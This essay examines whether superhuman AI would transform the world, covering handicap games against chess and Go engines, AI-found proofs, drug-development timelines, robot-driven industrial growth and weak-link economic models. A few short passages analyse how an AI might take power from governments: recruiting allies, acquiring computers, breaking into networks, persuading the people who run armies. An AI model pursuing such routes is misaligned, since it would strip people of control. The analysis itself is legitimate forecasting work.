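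Leela can give away much more at faster speeds, because a good deal of its advantage disappears when humans have time to think. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost a blitz match 14–2 when Leela started without a knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, and that he had earlier drawn a match at the even faster bullet speed when it started without its queen. Without a rook, Leela performed nearly 600 rating points better in blitz against top grandmasters than in the slow games in Jerusalem.

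In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, did better than many expected against the program KataGo, winning 2–1 with two extra stones at the start of each game. He won the last game by 11.5 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse told the blogger Frank Lantz that this handicap is worth about 18 points, and that another top program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap. The organisers had turned off KataGo's special mode for handicap games, and according to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, the program had 20 seconds a move while Shin had five hours.

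The advantage of superhuman skill in these games is large but finite, and it can be worth a knight or a queen for the same program, depending on the time limit. A program that starts a rook down is in a lost position and can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, no human won a game with a measured accuracy below 97%, and some lost with more than 90%. The faster and more complicated the contest, the more it favours skill over material.

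It is hard to say which kind of contest a conflict between AI and governments would be. Governments would start with far more resources and could try to keep the conflict slow, but there would be no fixed rules, so an AI could recruit allies or acquire more computers midway through. Governments might also be able to shut the AI down if they started to lose, which chess players can't do to Leela.

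### Mathematics

AI made its clearest advance past human experts in mathematics, in less than a year. On 12 June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems, and still fell short of top mathematicians. By the time Smith wrote his essay in July, an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

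On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of continuous work if they all worked throughout. According to a post by Terence Tao, a heavily AI-assisted proof that doesn't need the outside force was released in November by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude came the same month.

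Machines went so far in mathematics partly because a proof needs no new data, since theorems follow from the axioms. It also helped that checking a proof is easier than finding one, especially when a computer does the checking.

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts will include at least one success about 63% of the time, and 50,000 attempts more than 99% of the time. A checker can then pick out an attempt that worked. Ten thousand guesses at the winner of an election are much less useful, because nobody can tell which are right until the votes come in. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, makes a similar distinction between mathematics, coding and most administrative work, which he considers easy, and the complex systems that make up most of the universe, where a better reasoner "doesn't produce new facts".

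Agents that succeed by trying thousands of times may have speed and numbers without being more intelligent in Chollet's sense, as his defenders could argue. But the premise at issue is about capability, and 10,000 tireless competitors can beat a person even if each is only moderately clever. Chollet's stronger claim is that people can get most of these advantages from tools. Mathematicians had computers for decades without solving the Navier–Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for computers without AI.

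### Complexity and compounding

Some sceptics have tried to derive a limit on what intelligence can achieve from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For many important problems, every known method takes exponentially more work as the problem gets bigger. The sceptics argue that a much better mind could therefore solve only slightly bigger problems, and would gain little from doing so. The former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold concluded that, at least for now, people who are good at solving such problems will not run out of things to do. Gwern replies that Go is just as hard in this formal sense, and machines already play it better than any human.

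Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, but people solving practical problems generally don't need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet Gwern notes that researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem to make it easier, as warehouse operators do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are.

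The same example also supports a point that Gwern does not make. The problem's complexity was no barrier to finding a route within 0.0474% of the best possible, but no future intelligence can shorten that route by more than 0.0474%. Like Chollet's ball once it is very round, the route has almost no room left for improvement.

Gwern's other main argument is that small advantages compound. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)), or 94% of the points. If that were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Much smaller advantages also add up over a long enough contest. A player who wins 55% of games would win a five-game match 59% of the time and a 101-game match about 84% of the time.

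Whether better accuracy has diminishing returns depends on how many decisions must all be right. An insurer who is 90% sure there will be no claim on a $1 million policy must charge at least $100,000 to break even. At 99% certainty the break-even price falls by $90,000, and at 99.9% by only another $9,000, so each tenfold cut in error is worth a tenth as much as the last. But if a plan has 100 steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, it succeeds 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step and 90% of the time at 99.9%. With 1,000 steps, the less accurate planner almost never succeeds, while the more accurate one still succeeds 37% of the time. Writing software and proving theorems are mostly like the second case.

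Diminishing returns also don't imply small consequences. Gwern points out that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans went to the Moon. Whether diminishing returns would slow AI research is a separate question, because the AI produced by each round of research also does the next round.

### Copying, tacit knowledge and cloud laws

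Smith thinks individual minds may be near their limit, but he still expects large gains from AI. The most straightforward gain comes from copying. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more agents. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. AI would increase output as machines did in the industrial revolution, whether or not it was cleverer than the people using it.

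Copies do not always help, though. In the Metaculus summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots together. The larger team included many weak bots, so this does not cleanly test copying, but it does show that adding many forecasters can fail to add accuracy. Copies help most where the work divides into parts, or where an easy check can pick the best attempt.

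Smith also expects AI to capture knowledge that no one can write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how this is done, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. If a rare-earth refinery put sensors throughout its plant and recorded its workers' movements, an AI could suggest small improvements and learn from the results of each one. The AI would need patience and a large memory more than brilliance. Someone would also have to try each suggestion in a working plant, so the process would be slower than searching for a proof.

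Smith's most speculative idea is that some parts of the world follow "cloud laws", regularities that are real enough to use but too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress, and then AI models learned to write like people without anyone understanding how. Smith wonders whether economics, plasma or turbulent air might be similar. If so, the error that Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible would, in some fields, be irreducible only for people. But language is a favourable case because it has an enormous written record. Many important events, such as wars and financial crises, are rare, so a machine has few examples from which to learn a complicated pattern.

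### Different returns for different tasks

The evidence from 2026 fits the view that more intelligence keeps improving results on some tasks but not others. Returns to intelligence look likely to flatten where the answer depends on facts nobody has, as with elections or next month's weather, and where existing answers are already close to the best possible, as with routes between cities. Returns look steep where a search can go through many candidates and a quick test can recognise a good one, as in much of engineering design when a simulation or quick test can check the results. They also look steep in long chains of work that reward reliability, and where reacting sooner than an opponent matters more than seeing further ahead.

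Writing a computer virus, breaking into a network or designing a weapon does not require forecasting elections better than Polymarket, so the argument for an extreme future would not be refuted if more intelligence stopped improving forecasts. That limit would matter more for an AI that had to seize power in a single attempt, without practice. Its plan would depend on how governments, soldiers and crowds reacted to something that had never happened before, and the AI might be guessing about that much as we would. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI with a large enough lead could guess wrong and adjust. How large a lead it could get depends on how quickly it could turn its ideas into working machines.

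## How far do experiments, energy and machines set the pace?

Faster thinking doesn't make cells divide faster. Anthropic's Dario Amodei takes such limits seriously in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what AI could achieve if all goes well. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force without enough planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, an economy with plenty of intelligence would be limited by other inputs, which Amodei tries to identify.

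Amodei names five limiting factors. The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and governments, which he thinks have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Physical laws cap the speed of signals, the density of chips and the energy efficiency of computing.

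Of these limits, only the physical laws are absolute, though the limit on predicting chaotic systems is nearly as firm. Given time, intelligence can get round many of the others. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, physicists might build a bigger accelerator, and governments might accept better-designed clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve, heavily at first and less over time. But getting round a limit often takes physical work too, such as digging the tunnel for a bigger accelerator.

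### A new drug, step by step

The table below splits the development of an ordinary drug into stages, with round, illustrative durations. The last column is a rough guess at how long each stage would still take if design, planning, analysis and paperwork took no time.

| Stage | Usual time (years) | Time with instant thinking (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 4 | 1 |
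| Animal and safety tests | 1 | 0.75 |
| Small human trials, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 1 |
| Medium-sized trials, to see if it works | 2.5 | 2 |
| Large trials, to confirm it | 3 | 2.5 |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 13 | 7.5 |

An infinitely fast thinker would cut the total time by about 40%. More than half of that reduction would come from the first stage, though chemists or robots would still have to make the molecules and test them on cells. The trials would be only slightly shorter, because researchers would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait.

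AI could also run many projects at once. With enough laboratories and volunteers, a thousand drugs would take the same seven and a half years as one. Patients would notice little until the drugs arrived, so medicine could seem ordinary for a decade and then change a great deal in the next.

Amodei expects faster trials mainly because better drugs are easier to test. He argues that much of the slowness comes from measuring the effects of drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so if one drug needed a trial of 2,500 people, a drug with five times the effect would need about 100.

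The covid vaccines show how fast testing and approval can go. Regulators approved them in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. But they were an unusually favourable case, because they worked very well and so many people were catching the virus that trials could soon measure the effect. A smaller trial also can't speed up the discovery of a side effect that takes two years to appear. Drugs against ageing are the hardest case, because ageing takes decades, and researchers would need a reliable early sign in the body that a drug was slowing it.

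Amodei's forecast for medicine allows about a year per drug and a few tries at each problem. If a drug does take a year, researchers could make up to ten tries in a decade, each building on the last, but at seven and a half years per drug they could complete only one. So his timetable depends less on how fast AI thinks than on whether it can find drugs good enough to need only short trials.

### A century in a decade

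Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, many of which could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for gene editing in general. Amodei thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

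The CRISPR story is good evidence that a lack of insight sometimes held up progress. But people tell it because the idea worked. Plenty of other curiosities from the 1980s must have looked equally promising and led nowhere, and researchers usually need experiments to tell which leads will prove useful.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research non-profit Forethought make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They estimate that to fit a century of progress into a decade, total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. This allows for progress getting harder as the easy ideas run out, and for extra researchers partly duplicating one another's work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once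 it has matched the human total, which comes to nearly ten million-fold over ten years.

They accept that slow experiments would reduce the effect, so they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. AI would still supply about a thousand times more effort than that. They also argue that researchers with unlimited thinking time would design far better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They point out that average progress matters more than progress in the slowest field, so mathematics, computing and computational biology could deliver a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none.

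The argument about averages is sound, but it weakens the forecast's implications for ordinary life. MacAskill and Moorhouse list penicillin, jet aircraft, the contraceptive pill and high-yield crops among the last century's advances, and people had to make, test and distribute all of them. A century's worth of theorems and algorithms would count towards the average without changing daily life nearly as much. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude is perhaps a small example.

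The 10,000-fold allowance depends on how well thinking can replace physical work. Suppose research output is *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is thinking and *P* is laboratories, equipment and manual work. If *C* rises 10,000-fold and *P* doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 10,000^0.7, or about 630, which is just enough. In this formula, more thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories.

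In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favorable formula, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. Their ten million-fold increase would then speed up progress only about 13-fold, and less once ideas become harder to find, so a century of progress in a decade is no longer assured. Economists' weak-link models, in which the slowest tasks hold back all the others, imply an even smaller speedup. The forecast is therefore plausible, but its margin of safety is much smaller than the apparent thousandfold.

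### Robots that build robots

But AI might build more laboratories and equipment. Until now, machines have needed people to run them, so a country that keeps adding machines runs out of workers. If AI could do the thinking and robots the manual work, mines, factories and power plants could produce more of the same, along with more robots, without that shortage. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

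They expect output to double every few years at first, or even every few months. The slower figure comes from building times. Suppose automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are always doing so. Their number then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. The faster figure comes from the return on investment. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would earn $225,000 a year and pay for itself in less than six months.

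The slower figure leaves out the time it takes to get permits, and the faster one is based on today's wages, which robots would push down as they spread. Both assume robots that can replace almost any skilled worker. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that growth in nature can be much faster, since fruit flies can double their total weight in under a week, though robots, unlike fruit flies, would have to make their own steel.

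Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder combines US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others with data on each industry's buildings and equipment to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. A simplified economy that makes only machines shows how this works. If the machines replace those that wear out and also add to the stock at a continuously compounded rate of 56% a year, the stock doubles in ln 2/0.56, or about 1.2 years.

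That is Binder's figure for an automated American economy that uses its equipment as intensively as today's does. Running everything around the clock raises the rate to 79% and cuts the doubling time to ten and a half months. These figures assume no new technology beyond the AI and robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* lets the automated economy choose cheaper methods, and its central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

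The present economy can't immediately grow that fast, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* follows the transition industry by industry and treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years energy output would take to multiply after full automation, with steady 3% annual growth for comparison.

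| | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Equipment used around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Growth of 3% a year | 23 | 47 | 70 |

The first two rows assume that new plants start work the moment investors pay for them. With realistic building times, the first doubling in the around-the-clock case takes about four years instead of 2.4. Binder also assumes a planner who always invests where it will speed growth most, while people consume what they do now. Real investors would make mistakes and voters would want some of the gains, but his results don't change much when he lets consumption rise. Even if people reinvested only 30% of output and every project took a year to start working, energy output would double within seven years.

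Computer chips may be a more serious problem. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could delay everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could spend more on them. This is only partly reassuring, because an input can be essential even if it is a small share of costs, and Binder accepted that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. Oil would also run short once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

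Another reader asked who would want all this output ("who is buying a car every other day?"). Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting to stay ahead of their rivals. That seems likely in an arms race, but it means explosive growth requires a motive as well as robots. People who had the machines and no rivals to fear might choose more leisure instead.

### Robots and electricity in 2026

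The industrial explosion has not started. The world had 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, up 9% in a year, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in GMT8 Press' *China has the largest stock of industrial robots in the world* (2025). At that pace the number doubles every eight years. The federation forecast 575,000 new installations for 2025 and more than 700,000 a year by 2028, with annual installations growing about 7% a year. American factories and other businesses installed 38,000 in 2025, according to the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

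The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, though from a tiny base. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, but the exact number is unknown. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites another firm's count of 19,100 for the same period, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that China alone shipped more than 40,000. Even the highest count is less than 1% of the industrial robots already at work, and many of the Chinese humanoids that have reached factories are on trial production lines.

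Robots are already fairly cheap. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. Businesses haven't rushed to buy millions of them, which suggests that the robots can't yet do the work. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He wrote in August that AI was not close to doing everything a skilled employee can, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

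Electricity is harder to assess, because nobody knows how much computing an artificial worker would need. Binder's series uses an estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second would match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that and draws about 12 kilowatts. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a server running nonstop could do the work of about 130 people. Replacing all of America's roughly 160 million workers would then take 1.2 million servers and 15 gigawatts, about 3% of the country's average electricity use. At Binder's price of $425,000 per server, including the building and cooling, they would cost about $520 billion.

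But the plausible range for the brain estimate covers a factor of 10,000. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, the servers would use three times as much electricity as the United States does now, and would cost more than the country produces in a year. The growth of AI would then depend on how fast power stations could be built, and they are among the slowest things to build. Training new models also uses a lot of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped the growth. At the recent pace of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years.

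### Speed, order and destination

Physical limits mostly affect how fast things change and in what order. Mathematics and software change first because they need the least from the outside world. In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months of full automation, construction takes longer, and energy takes longest. Treatments for diseases that progress slowly would arrive late, and proof that a drug extends life would come later still. For some years, AI could astonish specialists while hospitals, roads and power lines looked much as they do now.

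The premise that capability converts quickly into power over the physical world is therefore doubtful if it means rebuilding that world within months, but harder to dismiss if it means taking control of what already exists. An AI or a government that wanted power could break into computer networks, or pay and persuade the people who run today's factories and armies, without waiting for new power stations.

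Physical limits do not keep the world ordinary in the long run either. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times as much. Energy use would grow a hundredfold in about 13 years if it doubled every two years, or in about 156 years if it grew 3% a year.

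## Can a few unautomated tasks hold back the whole economy?

Binder's doubling times describe an economy in which machines already do every job. Many economists who expect slower growth doubt that full automation will come soon. They expect a long period when machines do most of the work and the tasks left to people limit growth. Economists call a task a weak link if output depends on it and it improves slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

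The idea that a few unautomated tasks can hold back the whole economy runs through much of the work of Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old and asked what could make growth explode. They found that bottlenecks might hold growth down, but that growth could explode if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas.

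### Unlimited software, 2% richer

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Below 1, the scarce input holds back the rest, as when a restaurant has free ingredients but only two cooks. Suppose output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on of many tasks, with weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The standard formula is:

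*Y*^((σ−1)/σ) = *a*₁*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *a*₂*Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

The formula is simpler when σ = 0.5, because every exponent equals −1 and it becomes 1/*Y* = *a*₁/*Y*₁ + *a*₂/*Y*₂ + … If the first task becomes infinitely productive, *a*₁/*Y*₁ falls to zero. That task no longer limits output, but it can't raise output any further, and the other terms don't change.

If the tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ−1)). At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. The table gives the factor for larger shares.

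| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The second row shows roughly what would happen if AI did everything a person can do at a computer, assuming this work earns half of all wages and so a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, making all of this work infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20%.

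There is decent evidence that σ is low. Christopher Tonetti and Jones note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are also below 1.

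But the formula assumes that workers stay in their current jobs. If AI did all computer work for free, the people who used to do it could become electricians or nurses, and more of the scarce tasks would get done. In the extreme case, where they and their equipment do the remaining work as well as those already doing it, the factor becomes (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)). The gain from automating a third of the economy at σ = 0.3 then rises from 19% to nearly 80%. The actual gain is probably between the two, depending on how quickly people can retrain. For software, the gain is small in either case.

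### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied American growth since 1950 to find out how much weak links have mattered so far. In their model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine first becomes cheap enough to take over a task, the firm saves nothing, because the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. Across the industries they studied, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

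They then estimated that if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. That is the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Better tractors and lathes would soon have added little to output, because the tasks people still did by hand would have limited it.

The argument is weakest in how they measured automation. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines perform, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". It puts the automated share of tasks in private business at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the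 true rate were half that, the gap between how fast machines and people improve would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical argument would fail. The argument therefore depends on a chatbot's guesses about work done as far back as the 1950s. The broad claim that growth came from giving machines more and more of the work is still more believable than the exact percentages.

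The same logic applies inside a single job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so AI that reads scans leaves radiologists doing more of the work that is still scarce. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

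### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to simulate the future. In the model, more output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They ran one simulation in which machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business since 1950, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, a scenario Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere".

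The numbers have moved between drafts. In May 2026 Jones presented newer results than those in the March draft, and the fast case had become faster:

| Growth in income per person, fast case | Start | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 slides | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.0% |

The fast case in the May version of Jones and Tonetti's paper has income at 3.2 times what steady 2% growth would have produced by 2040, and 23.5 times by 2050. In the slow case, growth takes more than half a century to rise from 2% to 3%, and income in 2060 is only 15% above the old trend (13% in the March draft). Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

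The slow case is an ordinary-seeming future almost by definition. The fast case comes from economists often cited for the view that AI's effects will be gradual, but it would not seem ordinary, because an economy growing at 13% doubles in under six years. The fast case also starts at more than twice the historical growth rate, so it assumes the acceleration has already begun.

Each case has three versions, depending on what happens to the last human tasks. Either 3% of tasks stay human forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. If some tasks stay human forever, growth ends up at only 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. But in the slow case the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so people could not tell from a long stretch of calm growth which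 of these futures they were in.

Jones himself thinks AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he warns that weak links may speed up harm even as they slow the benefits. The Chinese edition of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), discloses that he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay.

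### How fast do the human tasks run out?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output per worker grows at roughly *x*/(1 − σ) a year as long as the share of income that goes to owners of machines holds steady. Here *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3, the historical rate of 1.7% gives growth of about 2.4%, close to the actual record. For growth of 10%, machines would need to take over 7% of the remaining human tasks every year, and for growth of 30%, about 21%.

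Growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over 15% of the remaining human tasks each year if σ = 0.5, and 24% if σ = 0.2. People who study AI disagree about the pace of automation by far more than this difference, so the choice of σ matters relatively little here.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model has nothing particularly "AI" about it, and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment and who could fill in for scarce people. Its parameters come from decades when nothing like current AI existed. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building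 them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the dispute comes down to robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, and how fast people improve would no longer limit the economy.

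The conditional part of this argument is right, as the last row of the table of factors shows. The 2030 date is much harder to accept, because today's humanoid robots can do so little work. Jones also mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race run by the American defence agency DARPA. But AI has improved much faster since then, and even if the forecast is a decade too early, ordinary growth would still end within most people's lifetimes.

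The last tasks left to humans may be checking machines' work rather than physical labour. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of having a machine do a task is falling faster than the cost of checking the result. Human verification would then become the constraint on growth. This seems likely in medicine or law, where someone has to answer for mistakes, and less likely in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof.

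### When machines can do everything

Once machines do every task, the weak-link formula stops applying and output depends only on capital (machines, buildings and so on): *Y* = *B* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *B* is how much each unit of it produces in a year. If people invest a share *i* of output and a share *d* of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate *i* × *B* − *d*. This rate doesn't fall as capital accumulates, because production no longer depends on labour.

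Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with investment at 20% of output, capital wearing out at 5% a year, and capital worth two and a half years of output, so *B* is 0.4. This equation then gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is not explosive. Growth would be 15% if people invested half of output, or 11% if they still invested 20% but machines became twice as productive. In the full model *B* keeps rising, so growth speeds up every year.

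A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives a similarly wide range, with annual growth of 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds to automation (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). Binder's much shorter doubling times come from an economy that reinvests nearly all of its extra output in machines. Full automation therefore makes explosive growth possible, but people would still have to choose to reinvest enough of the output.

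Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the fullest case for explosive growth, with three reasons why growth could speed up about tenfold. First, an economy with twice as many workers and machines should produce more than twice as much, because it can also support more researchers, whose ideas everyone can use. For most of the last century, higher output did not lead to more workers, because richer people did not have more children. AI would restore that link, since a richer economy can build more AI workers. Second, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. Third, much of the gain from automation could arrive at once if machines took over many tasks within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite others, including Philip Trammell and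 Anton Korinek, who have also set out models in which growth explodes.

Timing probably explains much of the disagreement between these models. If machines became infinitely good at 30% of all work, with σ = 0.3 and everyone free to move to other jobs, output would rise by about 66%. Spread over 30 years, that would add 1.7% a year to growth, similar to the growth rate in a good century. Over three years, it would add more than 18% a year. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find that growth in their own simulation could pass 20% when AI had automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% required automating between 50% and 70% of them. Such rapid growth ends unless further automation follows.

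In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also argues that another acceleration in growth would fit the historical record, since growth sped up enormously after the spread of farming and again after the industrial revolution. Two or three accelerations in 10,000 years are not many to generalise from, but they show that 150 years of steady growth can't settle the question either.

### Five assumptions and a bet

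Ben Moll, an economist, and Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In their essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), they write that a slightly modified undergraduate growth model easily produces it. They are also very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. At that rate, the economy would roughly double in 15 years. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% over the next ten to reach the same size.

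They argue that predictions of double-digit growth rest on five unstated assumptions, all of which must hold. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy, not just software. People must keep spending heavily on whatever machines make. Someone must want to buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. And AI must speed up technological progress by automating research.

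A similar argument to the weak-link one concerns spending. When machines make something very cheaply, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on things machines can't supply, such as land or a teacher who knows their child. The fast-growing sectors then shrink as a share of GDP, as computers have. This could limit measured growth even if AI could do every job, because some customers will pay for a human to do the work.

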